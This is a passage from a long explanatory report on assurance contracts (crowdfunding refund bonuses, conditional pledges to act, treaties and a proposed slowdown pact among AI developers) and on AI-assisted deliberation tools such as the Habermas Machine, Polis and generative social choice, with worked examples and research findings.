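The closest thing to a proper field trial is a pilot that Liu and colleagues ran in Rhode Island in April and May 2014. They asked residents to help pay a farmer to delay mowing a ten-acre hayfield so that bobolinks, a declining species of songbird, could nest there. Protecting a field for a year cost about $5,000. They mailed 2,000 letters in five versions, assigned at random. All five promised a refund if the campaign failed, and three also offered a bonus of $20 or $40 to anyone who gave at least $40 or $60.

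About a quarter of the letters were undeliverable. The 1,517 that arrived raised $4,377 from 66 donors, and past supporters of the project gave 42% of it. Neither the bonus nor the suggested minimum had a significant effect on how many people gave. The averages that Liu and colleagues report for each version imply that a delivered letter raised about $2.70 with a bonus and $3.20 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They describe the direction of some of the bonus's effects as encouraging, but this depends on splitting the 66 donors into still smaller groups.

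The pilot was too small to answer the question. Around 4% of recipients gave, and a trial that could reliably detect a rise to 6% would need roughly 1,900 delivered letters of each kind. Some residents found the offer strange, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people may wonder why a charity would pay its donors when a project fails. The bonuses were also a financial risk, because in the worst case the researchers would have owed $4,960, about the cost of the field.

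Ordinary crowdfunding offers only indirect evidence. Cason and colleagues cite a crowdfunding blog's estimate, retrieved in May 2024, that 36% of Kickstarter projects reach their goal, compared with 9% on Indiegogo. Kickstarter's refund rule may explain part of the gap, but they point out that the two sites also attract different projects. Missing the goal matters less to most Indiegogo fundraisers, who choose to keep whatever they raise. Half the money is still useful for paying someone's medical bills, though not for building a bridge.

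Campaigns with refund bonuses have been few and small. The 2023 post *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* lists four, only one of which reached its target. It raised $300 from 20 people for the Center for Election Science, a voting-reform group, and the last three people pledged in the final half hour. Panickssery's campaign for a book review fell one backer short. His later attempt to raise $700 for house dinners in Berkeley also failed, after its payment links had not worked for the first few days. The fourth campaign sought play money for a dark mode on the prediction-market site Manifold. It missed its target, but the site added the feature anyway.

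Yaseen Mowzer's post was itself a fifth campaign, which raised $2,172.67 against a target of $629 for a month's work building a platform for such contracts. This is weak evidence that the bonus helped, because most of the money arrived after Tabarrok had promoted the campaign on his blog. People also kept giving after the campaign had reached its target, presumably because they liked the idea, since they could no longer earn a bonus or affect the outcome.

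Prediction markets, which Mowzer recommends for setting targets, did not predict these cases especially well. Bettors gave the book review a 90% chance of success, but it failed. They gave Mowzer's campaign about a 45% chance at $629, and it raised more than three times that amount.

Mowzer's platform, EnsureDone, opened in November 2023 with three projects. Six months later, Cason and colleagues thought it was too early to evaluate the projects, and there seems to be no published account of how they ended. A reader of Mowzer's post suggested that people didn't understand refund bonuses and took them for a scam, and Mowzer agreed that this was the main problem. Another reader asked whether American law might treat the promise of a bonus as a security, which would bring heavy regulation.

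Other uses are just as poorly documented. Cason and colleagues mention that Próspera, a private city in Honduras, has paid for local public goods this way, but they give no results. HN Showcase, a directory of software projects, lists a newer marketplace called Piecely, where creators can stake their own money as a refund bonus. But only paying backers can decrypt the finished work, so it isn't a public good. There appear to be no randomised field trials from 2025 or 2026.

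### How much do the student groups tell us?

Success rates in the laboratory and on Kickstarter measure different things, although Mowzer's post takes the laboratory gain from bonuses as a guide to what they could do on Kickstarter. The rates are similar (43.5% in the laboratory without bonuses), but Cason and colleagues deliberately made every project worth more than it cost, so every laboratory failure was a coordination failure. Many Kickstarter projects probably fail because not enough people want them. A refund bonus shouldn't rescue those, and if it did, backers would be worse off.

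The students were also a captive audience. An experimenter read them the rules, they had nothing else to do for two minutes, and they could be sure of getting their bonus. In Rhode Island, about 96% of the people who received a letter gave nothing. Some may have feared that too few others would give, which a bonus could help with, but many more probably never read the letter or didn't care about bobolinks.

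The stakes were also low. An average student in a funded group gained about 60 cents from a project, and the 20% bonus on a typical pledge was worth about 12 cents. It's hard to know which way this biases the results. Larger bonuses might get more attention, but they would also attract more people who hope the campaign fails.

The experiments are most informative about small groups whose members already know that a project is worth having, such as ten neighbours on an unpaved road. The study of inventors and investors is probably more informative about strangers on the internet. In that study, inventors with a good project earned $2.39 on average when they offered a bonus and $1.65 when they didn't, but they didn't offer one 30% of the time. Cason and colleagues suspect that unfamiliarity explains much of the reluctance to use refund bonuses, and note that wheeled suitcases also took years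 to catch on. But they acknowledge that, as academics, they may be missing constraints that real fundraisers face.

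## Can assurance contracts organise actions as well as payments?

People can promise to strike, move house, sign a letter or stop developing a product if enough others join, just as they can pledge money on that condition. But promises to act are much harder to enforce, because an action such as a strike can't be handed to a third party in advance, the way crowdfunding pledges can be held in escrow until the campaign succeeds or fails.

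Whoever runs an assurance contract has up to five jobs to do:

| Job | Money in escrow | Promise to act |
|---|---|---|
| Record the pledge | Collect the money | Write down a promise, which costs nothing to make |
| Keep it private until the threshold | Seldom matters | Essential if an employer could punish early pledgers |
| Confirm that pledgers are eligible and distinct | Seldom matters, since anyone's money will do | Essential, since one worker with ten accounts adds one striker |
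| Trigger everyone at once | Release the money | Tell everyone to begin, and hope they do |
| Check who complied | Nothing left to check | Check each person, often with no good way to do it |

Suppose workers promise to strike once 150 of them have signed up. When the 150th signs, each of them still has to decide whether to walk out. If strikers are safe in large numbers and want to take part, a worker who expects the others to keep their word will strike too. Assurance was the only problem, and the contract has solved it. But suppose the promise is to give up meat for the climate's sake. A pledger who would rather free ride can sign, wait for the threshold to be met, and go on eating meat.

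Some actions can be made more like payments. A co-founder of CollAction, a website for conditional pledges, describes two ways to do this in *CollAction history and lessons learned*. Pledgers could pay a deposit and get it back once they have acted, although somebody would still have to check that they had. If the action is switching to another bank or energy supplier, they could instead give their details in advance and authorise the site to make the switch when enough people have joined. He warns that each extra demand is likely to reduce the number of people who sign up.

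### Names that stay hidden until there are enough

A third party can also hold signatures. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, proposes a Social Assurance Contract, in which people privately sign a controversial statement and an administrator publishes all the names together only if enough people sign. This removes the risk of speaking up when few others do and facing an employer's retaliation almost alone. An anonymous survey can show how many people agree, but it doesn't produce a group willing to say so in public.

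Cashman's model compares the contract with speaking openly. A person gains e from having their name on the statement and loses ℓ(y) to retaliation, so speaking openly is worth e − ℓ(y). The loss falls as y, the share of the group named, rises. (His formula also multiplies the loss by people's sensitivity to it, which equals 1 in the examples below.) Signing the contract takes some trouble, k, so it is worth e − ℓ(y) − k if the share who sign reaches the threshold and −k if it doesn't.

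One of his numerical examples can be read as a university with 1,000 academics. Of these, 200 will sign whatever happens, and Cashman calls them the vanguard. The threshold is 700 names. The cost of retaliation falls steadily from 0.80 if only the vanguard is named to zero if everyone is, and signing costs 0.06. Take an academic outside the vanguard who values speaking at 0.35:

| | Only the vanguard joins | Everyone joins |
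|---|---|---|
| Speaks openly | −0.45 | +0.35 |
| Signs the contract | −0.06 | +0.29 |

The contract greatly reduces the loss from failure, but it doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, because signing still loses 0.06 if nobody outside the vanguard is expected to sign. Cashman deals with this problem using a method called global games. He assumes that people have slightly different impressions of how favourable conditions are, so someone on the borderline between joining and staying out can't tell how many others will join and treats every level of turnout as equally likely.

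For this academic, the average cost of speaking openly is then 0.40, but speaking is worth only 0.35, so they stay silent. The contract succeeds at 37.5% of the possible turnouts, where the average cost is only 0.15. Signing therefore gains the academic 0.20 in 37.5% of cases, or 0.075 on average. This is more than the 0.06 cost of signing, so they sign.

In general, if w is the fraction of the undecided who must sign to reach the threshold, the contract lowers the value that a person must place on speaking by

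w × (average cost below the threshold − average cost above it) − k/(1 − w)

Here that is 0.625 × (0.55 − 0.15) − 0.06/0.375 = 0.09. People who value speaking between 0.31 and 0.40 will sign the contract but would not speak openly. The threshold must also be high enough that the people the contract recruits would be content to be named if the group only just reached it.

This advantage disappears if a larger group is no safer than a small one, or if the vanguard is already big enough to reach the threshold. Publishing the names after a failure removes it too, leaving only the disadvantages of signing. The argument also depends on a vanguard that would reach the threshold by itself in very favourable conditions. Otherwise, the reasoning that leads others to sign can't begin, so the contract can only enlarge an already committed group.

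Even when the contract works, the gain may be modest. In another example, Cashman rates conditions from 0 to 1, and people join the contract once conditions reach 0.618, but would speak openly without it only once they reach 0.643. If all conditions were equally likely, the contract would change the outcome about 2.5% of the time. His results are theoretical, and he suggests experiments that could test them.

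Signers need to trust whoever runs the contract, because an employer could set up a false one to collect the names of dissenters. With the university's numbers, Cashman's formula implies that the academic who values speaking at 0.35 should refuse to sign if the chance of a trap is above about 1.7%. Above about 4%, anyone still willing to sign would have spoken openly anyway. To reduce this risk, independent counsel or a regulator could hold the names, or the list could be encrypted so that several trustees have to cooperate to open it.

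Signers may also recant as soon as the list appears, and some may have planned to. If only those who stand by the statement protect one another, the threshold has to allow for those who recant. If a letter needs 200 lasting signatures and as many as 30 signers might recant, the threshold should be 230.

### The Point, CollAction and Spartacus

Several websites have tried to organise conditional action for the general public. The best known was The Point, which Andrew Mason launched in November 2007. Anyone could start a campaign asking people to give money or do something together, and nobody had to act until a "tipping point" of people had joined. Stepanek reported in *Clout Sourcing* (c. 2008) that the site had produced a few dozen demonstrations, more than 50 charity fundraisers and dozens of petition drives. Campaigns did not often succeed. Mason considered this part of the design, because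 only campaigns with a committed crowd were supposed to go ahead.

That is a fair defence of any one failed campaign, because the participants lost almost nothing when it failed. It is less convincing for the site as a whole, because many campaigns had little chance of succeeding. One aimed to make Exxon lower its petrol prices. Mason himself proposed a $10 billion dome to keep snow off Chicago, according to EBSCO's *Andrew Mason*. The site also made hardly any money, as ICMR's *The Rise and Fall of Groupon Inc* records.

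Some users of The Point started campaigns to get discounts from local businesses, and Mason built a new site, Groupon, around the idea in late 2008. According to Kiplinger's *Groupon*, everyone got the day's deal if a certain number of people signed up and agreed to pay. By 2012 Groupon had 150 million subscribers (Smith 2012). Groupon kept The Point's threshold but avoided nearly all the difficulties of collective action. Buyers contributed only money, only those who paid got the discount, and no one risked retaliation for taking part.

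CollAction kept organising actions rather than payments. Its founders began with small campaigns, such as a month without meat, and later concentrated on one that asked people to buy fewer new clothes. About 30,000 people made commitments through the site. But a co-founder admits that the team never found an adequate way to make sure people acted after a target was reached, so the number of commitments is weak evidence of how many people changed what they did.

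He also found that many participants didn't need the assurance. In surveys, a substantial share said they had joined because others would, but some wanted a push to do what they had already planned, and others thought it was more fun in a group. Many of the campaigns also had no real tipping point. Buying fewer clothes, for example, does some good however many others do the same. Organisers underestimated the work of publicising a campaign, and funders preferred concrete projects to a general platform. CollAction sold its software to one municipality, which never used it.

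Spartacus, founded by Jordan Braunstein, focuses on riskier actions and hides people's names until a campaign reaches its threshold. Spartacus.app's funding page describes a sample campaign in which an engineer at an AI company is worried about dangerous features in the company's next release. He privately gathers commitments from colleagues, and once enough have joined, they see one another's names and demand a halt and an ethical review. Identity checks or individual invitation codes keep outsiders from signing. The first action is only to join a group chat, which is an easy promise to keep.

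Checking that signers work at the company can conflict with protecting them, because the employer may want that same proof. People who tried Braunstein's prototype would not trust a process that let the administrator see who had signed. He and his collaborator then built a more polished version, but it lacked the cryptography needed to hide names from the platform itself, which neither of them had the expertise to build. Spartacus also shows how many people have signed before it reveals who they are. That may encourage others to join, but Cashman points out that the employer can learn from a visible counter that a campaign is under way.

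By his own account, written in about spring 2026, Braunstein spent late 2024 and much of 2025 trying to arrange pilots with unions and non-profits, but few organisations wanted to be first to use an unknown platform. Small trials rarely reached their thresholds. Two successive engineers left, the second without warning. Braunstein then turned to AI safety and collected non-binding letters of intent from nine organisations, some of them outside that field, while he had eight to ten weeks of operating money left.

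Platforms for organising actions lacked trust, users and revenue, but a lack of suitable problems probably explains more of their difficulties than any of these. The Point and CollAction both attracted users, but many of them chose actions that were hopeless or needed no threshold. Revenue was always going to be difficult because a strike, unlike a crowdfunding campaign, produces no money from which the site can take a share. Braunstein also expected that even a very successful campaign might be a one-off, which gives people little reason to subscribe.

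Trust is decisive where hiding names would help most. A commenter on the Spartacus page observed that groups with little to fear can text a friend to say they are interested, while people with a lot to fear won't readily give their names to a stranger's website. That leaves few uses for a new, general-purpose platform. A union or professional body that people already trust would have a better chance. However, most of this evidence comes from founders, and three sites are too few to rule out bad luck or poor execution.

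Employees of AI companies can sometimes speak together without such a tool. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The statement apparently didn't require a minimum number of signatures to take effect. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signers, so few employees can have feared being alone. Cashman's contract would have added effort without any benefit. It might be more useful for a complaint about an employer's own product, which senior managers are less likely to sign.

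### Compacts and treaties

Conditional promises to act are older than these websites and don't need special software. The Free State Project, which the political scientist Jason Sorens started in 2001, asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature. It reached that number in February 2016, when about 2,000 people had already moved. By 2022, a year after the deadline, the total was roughly 6,000. Signing evidently committed people only weakly, but thousands did move, and there is no evidence that any of the websites has achieved as much.

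In the United States, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact addresses compliance by making the promise a law. A state that joins passes a statute giving its presidential electors to the winner of the national vote. The statute takes effect only when the member states together hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, so a state that joins early doesn't change how it awards its electors until then. By the end of 2024 the compact had 209 votes. It also restricts withdrawal in the last months of a presidential term, when a state might be most tempted to leave. Whether the compact would survive a court challenge is disputed.

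Treaties often work the same way, taking effect after a set number of countries ratify them. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 countries, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The second condition prevented small emitters from bringing the treaty into force alone. Russia's ratification met it, and the protocol took effect in 2005. A threshold can assure a country that others will join, but it doesn't stop them from leaving later, as Canada did in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target.

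Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off as in the village, where one holdout could stop the road if everyone had to sign. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear technology ratify it. This prevents any of them from free riding on the others' restraint, but it gives each a veto, and the treaty has never taken effect.

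### Would AI developers slow down if others did?

Anthropic has come closest to offering a conditional pledge. In an essay discussed in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It reasoned that a company pausing alone would change who was in the lead without making the world much safer, which fits the assurance problem.

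Still, this was a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour and did not commit the company to anything. Anthropic did not name the other developers or say how many of them would be enough. It acknowledged that developers would also have to settle what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. With these terms left open, a company that secretly wanted to keep going while its rivals waited could make the same offer, confident that nobody would ever declare the condition met.

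Governments have made similarly vague offers on other subjects. Before the 2009 climate talks, the European Union said it would cut emissions by 30% instead of 20% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. It did not define "comparable" precisely, and the higher target never took effect.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers slow the rate at which they improve their models, without stopping. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. That commitment is unconditional, so it isn't an assurance contract, but the evaluators could do the checking that one would need. He left common limits on the pace of progress to a later step, which he said would require coordination across the industry and some help from government.

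Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the general idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Hassabis added that the details needed working through. Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Outsiders can't measure how fast a company could otherwise have gone, so they would struggle to tell whether anyone had broken that promise. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

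Chinese developers had not joined, and Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. A contract whose threshold required only American companies would be easier to trigger but could support only a limited slowdown. Requiring Chinese companies as well could support a longer pause, but would give both the American and Chinese governments a way to block it.

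A real assurance contract might name six companies, including two in China. Once all six had signed, each would have to stop training models that met the criteria of a specified danger test. The contract would appoint someone to run the test and say when work could resume. Companies could sign privately, so that none appeared willing to stop while its rivals continued. Nobody has published such an agreement among the leading developers.

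One reason is American competition law. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its justification, and Felstead warns that they might see a joint pause that way. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause reliable would also prove that the companies had an agreement. He thinks separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be safer, though one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products.

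Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to the companies agreeing to do so together. If the plaintiffs win, the companies will have taken on the legal risk of an agreement without getting a promise that any of them could rely on.

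Amodei wants a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified danger levels, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. Unlike an assurance contract, such a law would also bind American companies that didn't want to sign. He thinks it is unlikely to pass in the near term.

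## How does an AI system find common ground in a group?

An assurance contract starts from an existing proposal, such as a road at a stated price. Many groups don't have a proposal yet, because their members disagree about what to do or don't know what the others think. The Habermas Machine is designed to write one statement that the whole group will endorse. Polis maps how opinions divide and picks out points that every camp supports. Generative social choice produces a short list of statements that represents each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

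An invented dispute over whether to ban cars from a village's main street can show how each one works. Ana wants a ban. Ben owns a shop there and depends on parking and deliveries. Cleo likes the idea of a ban, but her mother can't walk far.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator they built. It communicates with each participant separately, so the participants never talk to one another. Google DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

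In the experiments, groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The machine then drafted possible group statements and held a simulated election among them, using two language models that DeepMind had trained for the purpose. The generative model writes the drafts from everyone's opinions. The reward model uses one person's opinion to predict how much that person would like a given draft.

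To train the reward model, the researchers had people rank four statements at a time. *habermas machine*, an explainer on LessWrong, describes how they split each ranking into pairs and trained the model to score the preferred statement higher. They trained the generative model on drafts that participants had rated highly.

Suppose the generative model writes three drafts for the village, and the reward model predicts these scores:

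| Draft | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars at all times | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Ban cars at weekends, except for deliveries and disabled people | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Allow cars and widen the pavements | 2 | 8 | 3 |

The machine uses the scores only to rank the drafts for each person. Every draft is somebody's favourite, so counting first choices would produce a three-way tie. Comparing the drafts in pairs gives a winner, the weekend ban. Ben and Cleo prefer it to the full ban, and Ana and Cleo prefer it to allowing cars, so it wins both comparisons by two to one.

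The machine uses a voting rule called the Schulze method. If one draft beats every other draft in this way, it wins. Sometimes no draft does, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rule then also counts indirect victories. If A beats B and B beats C, A has a chain of victories over C, and the chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. A draft wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

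Rankings also limit what people can gain by exaggerating. If the machine added up the scores instead, the weekend ban would win with 19 points. But if Ben wrote forcefully enough to raise his score for allowing cars from 8 to 15, that draft would win with 20. His ranking would stay the same, so this wouldn't help him under the Schulze method. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give this reason for preferring rankings, though an earlier version of the system combined scores.

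The real machine writes 16 drafts, keeps the predicted winner, and repeats this until it has four winners to show the group. The participants then rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method uses their rankings to pick one.

Each person then writes a private critique of the winning statement. Ben might point out that most of his customers drive in on Saturdays. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write new drafts, which go through the same simulated election and participant vote. Finally, everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

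When the researchers tested versions of the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of its statements. This suggests that the system's advantage comes more from choosing among drafts than from writing them. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The system doesn't check facts, however, so a group with mistaken opinions may get a mistaken statement.

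### Can a majority vote find common ground?

If Cleo instead ranked the full ban first, it would beat each of the other two drafts by two to one, even though Ben likes it least. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method lets even a slight majority override everyone else. Tessler and Bakker's team found that minority opinions do influence the machine's statements on average, but this doesn't guarantee protection for the minority in any given group.

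Chooi and colleagues would instead give every coalition of participants veto power in proportion to its size. A coalition of 30% of the participants could block a statement if there were some 70% or so of the possible statements that every member preferred to the blocked one. In a group of five with 16 drafts, one person alone could block their three least favourite.

A language model can write a practically endless number of statements, so "70% of the possible statements" needs a definition. Chooi and colleagues weight each statement by how likely the model is to write it. They prove that a random sample of drafts and participants is enough to find a statement that nearly meets the standard. Halving the permitted error, however, takes about four times as many samples.

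This weighting matters when a model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. The designers of the Habermas Machine chose the Schulze method partly because near-identical drafts don't split the vote. But if everyone regards the 99 neutral drafts as interchangeable, a slight majority that prefers the insult can get it chosen. Under the proportional veto, any minority of more than 1% could block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99% of drafts. The drawback is that whoever chooses the model also influences what each group can block. If the model mostly wrote insults, the minority would be much less able to block them. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that participants would have to find the choice of model broadly acceptable.

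In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) try to make a statement fair as it is being written. A language model represents each participant, using that person's opinion. The statement is written one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each participant's model rates the possible continuations. A search then looks for the text that scores best with the participant who likes it least. Blair and Larson report that the least satisfied participant does better with this method than with the Habermas Machine, but models stand in for the participants. The method also gives a lot of influence to anyone with an extreme view, since the least satisfied participant determines the score.

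### Polis

Polis dates from 2012 and became known through its use in Taiwan, where it helped the public deliberate on how to regulate Uber. Its basic method uses statistics rather than a language model. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who include its developers, explain the method in *Polis*.

The organiser opens a conversation with a few short statements. Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on. Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 of these conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse*. A typical conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, but a typical participant voted on only about 33 of them.

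Polis records the votes in a table, with 1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 for a pass. Suppose three more villagers join the discussion about the main street:

| | Ban cars | Keep parking outside the shops | Build a crossing by the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | −1 | not seen |
| Eva | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finn | −1 | 1 | 1 |

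Polis fills Dev's gap with 0.6, the average of the other votes on the crossing. (In a real conversation, it leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.) It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and uses them as the axes of a map. The main division here is between banning cars and keeping the parking, so Ben and Finn end up far from the other four. Filling gaps with averages makes people who voted on few statements look more moderate than they may be, so Polis moves them away from the centre of the map to compensate.

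Next, Polis groups people who are close together on the map. It tries different numbers of groups, up to five, to see which separates people best. It changes the number it displays only after a different number has come out best four times in a row. In the village it finds two groups, with Ana, Cleo, Dev and Eva in one and Ben and Finn in the other.

To find common ground, Polis estimates how likely each group is to agree with a statement:

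(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' results together. With the added 1 and 2, a few votes can't produce an estimate of exactly zero or one.

| Statement | Ana's group | Ben's group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars | 5/6 | 1/4 | 0.21 |
| Keep parking | 1/6 | 3/4 | 0.13 |
| Build a crossing | 3/5 | 3/4 | 0.45 |

The ban and the crossing each have four supporters, but the crossing scores more than twice as high because both groups tend to support it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group can keep a statement's score low if its members are united against it. Polis also lists the statements that set each group apart. By its estimates, Ana's group is 3.3 times as likely as Ben's to agree with the ban.

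The crossing may be a good idea, but it doesn't settle the argument about cars. The weekend ban might settle it, but Polis can't find that idea unless somebody submits it. The Habermas Machine can propose a compromise that nobody has thought of.

The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. If Eva, who opposes the crossing, had a group of her own, the crossing's score would fall from 0.45 to 0.19. Gelauff found that the software reported two groups, the smallest number it can choose, in 75% of the conversations with a recorded number of groups. When he recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so the outcome partly depends on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct, but there is some reason to doubt a headline saying that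 Polis found a public split into two camps. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no data, and suggests grouping methods that aim to represent participants fairly.

The order in which people see statements also affects how a conversation looks. Polis gives priority to statements that are new, divisive or widely supported. After ten votes each, a statement that everyone supports gets 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that everyone rejects. This helps popular ideas spread, but it also makes the conversation look more harmonious. Gelauff reports that a bug switched off these priorities from March 2025 to July 2026, so conversations from that period may not be comparable with earlier ones.

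### Generative social choice

Some disagreements have no compromise that both sides would accept. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues therefore look for a list of statements that may contradict one another. Social choice is the mathematical study of voting, and "generative" refers to the language model that writes the options.

Suppose the village council wants three statements that represent the six villagers. Each statement should then speak for two people. The procedure runs as follows:

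1. The language model writes the statement that would most please some pair of villagers, judged by the less pleased of the two. This might be a full ban, for Ana and Eva.
2. The procedure puts the statement on the list and sets those two people aside.
3. It repeats this with the four who remain, and then with the last two. Ben and Finn might get a statement in favour of parking, and Cleo and Dev one in favour of a weekend ban.

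Two of the three statements support some kind of ban, as do four of the six villagers. If the council had taken the three most popular statements, it might have received three versions of a ban and no statement representing Ben's side.

Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure gives a guarantee they call balanced justified representation. Take *n* people and a list of *k* statements, and match each person to one statement so that every statement has an equal share of the people, as nearly as possible. The guarantee rules out any group S, possible statement α and rating θ for which all of these hold:

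- S contains at least *n/k* people.
- Everyone in S would rate α at θ or higher.
- Everyone in S rates their own matched statement below θ.

A group that is large enough to deserve a statement and agrees on one can't be ignored entirely. The statement α can be anything someone could have written, including something no participant suggested.

To see why this works, suppose the list has five places and 20 people out of 100 would all give some statement at least 5 out of 6. All 20 are still available at the start of the round in which the procedure first sets one of them aside, so the model could write their statement. If it writes a different one, at least 20 people, including the person set aside, must also give that one at least 5.

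The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it ensures only that at least one member of such a group gets a statement they rate highly. With 100 people and five statements, up to 19 members of a like-minded group could still end up with a statement they rate lower.

Matching equal numbers of people to each statement also keeps the list from misrepresenting how common each opinion is. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, describe nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A list with one statement for each side ignores nobody, but it makes the two opinions look equally common.

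### What the language model has to do

The proof assumes that a language model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement, and can write the best possible statement for a given number of people in a group. No model can do either perfectly, so Fish and colleagues measured how close OpenAI's GPT-4o came, using opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents.

GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It wrote good statements for a given set of people but was worse at identifying which people could agree, so a clustering program did that instead. In a follow-up survey, 84 of 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the statement matched to them. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the same procedure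 should come closer to its guarantee as models improve.

Large groups are another difficulty because the model has to read something about everyone it is writing for. Fish and colleagues prove that if it can consider only an eighth of the participants at a time, no practical procedure can guarantee representation in every case. Their proof relies on contrived populations, in which the popular statements are hard to find among huge numbers of unpopular ones. If opinions vary in a more orderly way, a random sample of participants is enough. The sample size needed doesn't depend on how many people take part, but it grows steeply with the number of statements, so this approach suits short lists.

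Boehmer and colleagues made the method more practical. Their version limits the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors get larger, whereas the original proof applies only if the model makes no errors.

### One text, a map or a list

| | Habermas Machine | Polis | Generative social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People provide | Opinions, rankings and critiques | Votes and short statements | Opinions and sample ratings |
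| Who writes the statements | A language model | Participants and the organiser | A language model |
| Result | One text | A map of groups, with points they share | A list of statements that may conflict |
| Aim | A text that wins a vote within the group | Show where groups differ and agree | Ignore no large, like-minded group |
| Protection for minorities | Critiques, but no guaranteed veto | A group can lower a statement's score, if Polis recognises it as a group | A place on the list, if the group is large enough |

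These aims can conflict. A single text has to leave out or soften whatever would lose it support, while a representative list keeps the disagreement and leaves someone else to resolve it. The village needs something like the weekend ban if it has to vote on a plan next week. But if the council only wants to know what residents think, a compromise would hide that a third of them want no ban.

The systems also differ in how much they rely on guesses about people's preferences. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers preferences that Polis collects directly. Polis also guesses when it fills in missing votes, but anyone with the data can see which votes people actually cast. The Habermas Machine lets people correct its predictions by voting on its statements. Generative social choice has no such vote built in,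 so a bad prediction could match someone to a statement they reject. A later survey can reveal this, but the list of statements may already be in use.

Some newer systems use similar predictions for other purposes. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built *Agora* to teach people to find consensus. A student drafts a policy, sees its predicted support among 90 people whom an AI system has interviewed, and hears recorded clips of their reasons. The student then revises the draft to win more support. In the researchers' test, the predictions matched views the interviewees had already stated 82% of the time. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies ideas about proportional representation to the simulated people an AI system consults while preparing an answer for a user.

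An AI mediator can read a thousand opinions quickly, but people still have to write their own, read the results and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to reduce this work by having AI representatives deliberate for them.

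## Does AI mediation help real groups agree?

AI mediation can help people agree, but how much it helps seems to depend on what kept them from agreeing. The clearest gain so far comes from an experiment in which each member of a group held different information. A larger study found no significant gain in groups that came close to agreement without help. Outside the laboratory, organisers have found wide agreement on some divisive subjects, but it is harder to show that the agreement changed anyone's decision.

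### The Habermas Machine and its human rivals

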